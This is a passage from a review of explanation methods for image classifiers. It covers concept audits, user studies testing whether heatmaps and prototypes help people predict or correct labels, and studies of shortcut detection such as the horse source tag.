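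If a concept's map highlights a different part of the image from the one the concept is named after, that is stronger evidence that the name is wrong than that the map is. For example, if a CAV named "grey leg" responds to grey plumage, a faithful map should cover the plumage, and the name is the mistake. Aysel and colleagues describe their metrics as sanity checks, not measures of how useful an explanation is.

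### Auditing concepts by masking the image

In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) divide a retinal photograph into about seven segments, black out various combinations and record how a system's scores for lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc change. They also train a surrogate, but theirs predicts these changes from the list of blacked-out segments. It is made of many small decision trees and, on 40 photographs, explained 85 percent of the variation in scores from MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, and 51 percent for a vision-language model.

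The surrogate predicts concept scores, not a diagnosis, so these figures do not measure faithfulness in Kumar and Ahuja's sense. A classifier could ignore a concept whose score responds predictably to masking. The choice of surrogate also matters, since a linear one explained only 65 percent of the variation for MedSAM under the same weighting.

Mollapour and colleagues also tested whether masking more of a concept's evidence changed its score more. For the blood vessel concept, the correlation was between 0.58 and 0.71 on all four collections of photographs with the vision-language model, but ranged from 0.13 to 0.50 with MedSAM. The results differed enough between concepts that a good average for a system would not justify trusting each of its concepts.

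## Do the explanations help people predict and correct classifiers?

An explanation can reproduce a classifier's output exactly and still be of no use to the person reading it. People use explanations to predict the label a classifier will give a new image, to decide whether to accept a label it has already given, and to find out whether it relies on a shortcut. Someone who can do one of these can't necessarily do the others. For example, a person who knows dogs can reject the label "wolf" on a photograph of a husky without being able to predict how the classifier will label the next photograph. People can also often predict which of two photographs activates a channel, but that doesn't necessarily let them predict the label, because one channel is only a small part of the decision.

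### Predicting labels after seeing heatmaps

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heatmaps teach people a classifier's rule. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new images. Most groups saw a heatmap beside each image they studied. A baseline group saw none, and a control group saw maps of eye-catching regions, made without the classifier. Nobody saw a heatmap while predicting, because it could give the label away. For example, if a method coloured its maps red for "wolf" and blue for "husky", people could predict every label without learning anything about the classifier.

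The researchers recruited 1,150 people and analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks, or roughly 30 per group. In one task, an InceptionV1 network used the background, snow or grass, to tell huskies from wolves. In another, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople cannot tell apart by shape. In the third, a ResNet-50 classified foxes as kit foxes or red foxes and was wrong on half the images shown. The table averages the three tests. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

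| Shown while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Map made without the classifier | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| Gradient times input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |

Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad beat the baseline significantly on huskies and wolves, and the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did so on leaves. No method helped with the foxes.

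Colin and colleagues' explanation resembles Rudin's complaint that heatmaps show where the evidence is but not how the network uses it. A map that marks the snow shows the whole rule for telling huskies from wolves, but a map that marks the ears of both kinds of fox doesn't show how the network tells them apart. The researchers measured how similar the marked regions of the two classes looked and found that heatmaps helped less when the regions were more similar. Their explanation is plausible, but with only three tasks, some other difference between the tasks could also explain the result.

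Methods with better deletion scores were not more useful, and may have been slightly less so. Colin and colleagues find this alarming because the field uses such scores to measure progress. Deletion scores are a doubtful measure of faithfulness, though, so the result does not show that faithfulness is unimportant. Usefulness also depends on what the user needs to find out. Grad-CAM often misplaces its highlights, but that probably matters little when the user only needs to see that the classifier relies on the background.

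Heatmaps also helped little in the caption experiment by Kim and colleagues, where people correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52 percent of the time. Each of the 50 participants rated the importance of both to one network, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The experiment used integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and whenever the maps from one method conveyed the right answer, those from the other did not. Participants never saw TCAV scores, so the experiment does not show that TCAV would have helped them more.

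### Predicting labels from concepts

A list of concepts identifies the evidence, but people have to find the concepts in the image. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested this with 125 people and a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. Their explanations were weighted sums of concepts. One for "bedroom", for example, begins with 4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table and 1.3 for sky. Participants ticked the concepts they could see in each of ten images, while the screen showed the resulting scores for four classes. A comparison group saw ten example images for each class and no concepts.

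| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts present that people ticked | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | | 60.0% |

Guessing would give 25 percent. For the concept groups, the last column treats the class that scored highest given each person's ticks as that person's answer. The researchers used only images on which correct ticks give the classifier's own label, so all the errors in that column came from misjudging which concepts were present. The small advantage over example images is uncertain because individual scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points.

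When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked people to weigh simplicity against accuracy, 82 percent chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6 percent chose 64. They recommend a limit of 32. That limit is based mainly on preference, because people missed more than a quarter of the concepts even when there were only eight. Such mistakes are also a problem for concept bottleneck models, since a person who misjudges a concept will give the classifier a wrong correction.

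### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

The concepts are difficult for classifiers as well as for people. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a ResNet-18's features to detect the concepts in two popular collections. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images with the concept above those without it, and adjusted the scores for how common each concept is. For Broden, the collection behind Network Dissection, the median score was 7.6 percent for the concepts and 37.5 percent for the scene classes they are meant to explain. For the bird collection, the median was 2.3 percent for attributes and 65.9 percent for species.

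Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easier to learn than the class, because otherwise the network is unlikely to recognise the concepts first and infer the class from them. One method explained "bathroom" by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, but these concepts scored between 9.6 and 39.9 percent, below the network's score of 43.3 percent for bathrooms.

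This is a useful warning but too strict as a rule, because several unreliable signs can be reliable when combined. If three independent detectors are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority vote is right 78 percent of the time. A network could therefore recognise bathrooms from poorly detected toilets, showers and bathtubs. The low scores are still a reason to check whether it does.

The explanation also depends on the images used to make it. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), both parts of the Broden dataset. With ADE20k, the main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. They also used Network Dissection to name 123 channels, and 60 received very different names from the two datasets. For example, one channel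 was named "pool table" with one dataset and "horse" with the other.

They also trained concept activation vectors for the same 32 concepts on each collection. Both sets of vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC above 0.85, but the two vectors for a concept were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. This is probably because the collections show different things. For example, dogs appear in 12 percent of Pascal images and 0.5 percent of ADE20k images. The researchers advise using images similar to the classifier's training data, though few such collections have concept labels.

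### Recent studies of readable explanations

Discovery methods don't use fixed labels, but their concepts have to make sense to people. In a 2025 study of HU-MCD, Grobrügge and colleagues showed 41 people images, each with one region highlighted, and asked which of five concepts from the same class the region belonged to. Each person answered five questions per method. The classifier was a ResNet-50.

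| Method | Region matched to the right concept | Concepts people found recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70% | 67% |
| ACE | 43% | 46% |
| MCD | 31% | 50% |

Random guessing would score 20 percent, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored below that, which raises all the averages slightly. MCD's concepts were often recognisable individually but too similar to tell apart. Precise outlines evidently make concepts easier to read. But participants only matched pictures with pictures and never predicted what the classifier would do, so the study measures the concepts' plausibility, not whether they help people predict a label.

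In *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) turned photographs of faces into line sketches, rather than highlighting regions, as a way meant to explain a classifier of facial expressions. In the main experiment, 176 people saw photographs, heatmaps, sketches or simple outlines for a fraction of a second and named one of six expressions. At 33 milliseconds, the shortest duration, people matched the classifier's label significantly more often with sketches and outlines than with the original photographs. More viewing time helped with every kind of picture except the plain heatmap.

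The sketches convey the label quickly, partly because the program adjusts each drawing to resemble both the photograph and the predicted label. A sketch could therefore show an obvious smile even if the classifier had relied on something else. Zhang and colleagues note that they tested how well the sketches communicate, not how well people can predict the classifier. It would be worth hiding the explanation during the test, as Colin and colleagues did.

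### Accepting wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested how well four kinds of explanation help people decide whether to trust a classifier's label, in 19 studies with 50 people each. The four include BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches and shows it as a heatmap; ProtoPNet, the prototype network of Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues; and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed it. In the other, they saw four possible predictions for an image, each with an explanation but no class name, and chose the correct one. The table gives the results for bird species, and its last column covers images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

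| Explanation | Believed when right | Believed when wrong | Correct choice out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. When the classifier was wrong, people who saw Grad-CAM's maps chose the correct species only 26.4 percent of the time, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, although Grad-CAM looks much better in the last column. On such images, they identified the classifier's predicted species 53.6 percent of the time. The maps therefore conveyed the classifier's prediction better than the correct species. A faithful explanation should do this, since it presents the evidence that led to the wrong prediction. To catch the error, a user also has to know enough about birds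 to see that the evidence is poor.

*HIVE* cannot show that the explanations caused the misplaced belief, because it has no group that judged predictions without explanations. Without class names, such a group would have had no basis for its judgments. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also argues that the study treated prototype networks unfairly by hiding the similarity values they use and grouping the prototypes by class.

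Even so, the study found a problem with prototypes that does not depend on trust. People's ratings of how similar two patches looked had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores and no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's.

Participants nevertheless valued explanations. Kim, Meister and colleagues asked them how much more accurate a classifier without explanations would have to be before they would use it instead. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones.

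Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, did include participants who saw no explanation. They asked 320 laypeople to accept or reject a ResNet-34's labels; 161 judged ImageNet photographs and 159 judged dog breeds. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and most groups also saw a heatmap or three similar training images from the predicted class. One heatmap marked the most prominent object without using the classifier. Another, extremal perturbation, looks for a small region that keeps the class's score as high as possible. The table shows how often people accepted the label for ordinary photographs.

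| Shown with label and confidence | ImageNet, label right | ImageNet, label wrong | Dogs, label right | Dogs, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 86% | 39% | 75% | 58% |
| Grad-CAM | 89% | 41% | 78% | 61% |
| Extremal perturbation | 87% | 40% | 79% | 68% |
| Object map made without the classifier | 84% | 40% | 71% | 54% |
| Three training images | 89% | 37% | 80% | 67% |

On ImageNet, explanations hardly changed how often people accepted wrong labels. On dog breeds, extremal perturbation and training images raised that rate by about nine percentage points. Across all dog photographs, including those the researchers had altered to fool the network, people shown these two explanations judged 57 percent of labels correctly, significantly worse than the 62 percent for people shown only the confidence score. Many breeds look alike, so a heatmap on a dog's body or a photograph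 of a similar dog seems to confirm almost any label.

Nguyen and colleagues deliberately used many misclassified images. They also estimated the results for the original collections' mix of images, where most labels are right and being quick to accept them does less harm. In these estimates, people who saw training images did best on dog breeds, at 82.9 percent, although they had accepted two thirds of the wrong labels. An automatic rule that accepted labels above a confidence threshold scored 81.1 percent, and people with heatmaps did worse than the rule. On ImageNet, the rule scored 80.8 percent, people with only the confidence score 84.8 percent, and people with heatmaps up to 88.8 percent. The object map, which contains no information about the classifier, brought a similar gain, so at least part of the benefit of heatmaps may come from directing attention to the object.

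Expertise in machine learning did not change the ranking. In a separate test, five researchers using Grad-CAM were right 68 percent of the time and six using training images were right 77 percent of the time, though eleven people are too few for a firm conclusion.

### Finding a shortcut

The best-known success of heatmaps is exposing a classifier that used a source tag to recognise horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) showed that one relied on the horse and rider, while the other relied mostly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag. Removing the tag greatly weakened the second classifier's prediction, and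 adding it to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse".

The classifier that relied on the tag used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises statistics of small image patches, rather than a convolutional network. Removing the tag barely changed the neural network's output. But the neural network relied on a different shortcut, which the researchers missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. They found it with spectral relevance analysis, which computes LRP heatmaps for a whole class and groups similar ones, so a person can examine a few groups instead of thousands of images. One group of aeroplane heatmaps highlighted the padding added to make the photographs square, which was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes. Changing this padding strongly affected the network's output.

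These cases show that heatmaps can reveal an unsuspected shortcut, at least to specialists who examine the whole collection and then test what they find. The cases do not show how often shortcuts go unnoticed. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by adding artefacts to training images, so that they could verify which models relied on them. They then assessed heatmaps, concept activation methods and rankings of influential training images for a user who does not know what the artefact is. All three were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background.

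The two results are compatible. A source tag is a small, distinct object in a corner, so a heatmap that marks it looks wrong at once. A heatmap that marks a blurred background, which has no such object, looks much like one for a classifier that uses the scenery. Methods such as TCAV and ICON can test only for concepts that someone has listed, such as the lens that researchers listed for ICON's skin-lesion audit. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a way to compare all kinds of explanation on unknown shortcuts and concludes that some post hoc methods may detect them.

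Adebayo and colleagues also found false alarms, in which heatmaps suggested that a model relied on an artefact when it did not. A suspicious heatmap therefore needs a follow-up test, such as removing the source tag or moving it to another photograph. Even a confirmed shortcut can be hard to remove, as Pahde and colleagues found with the timestamp on two of their three networks.
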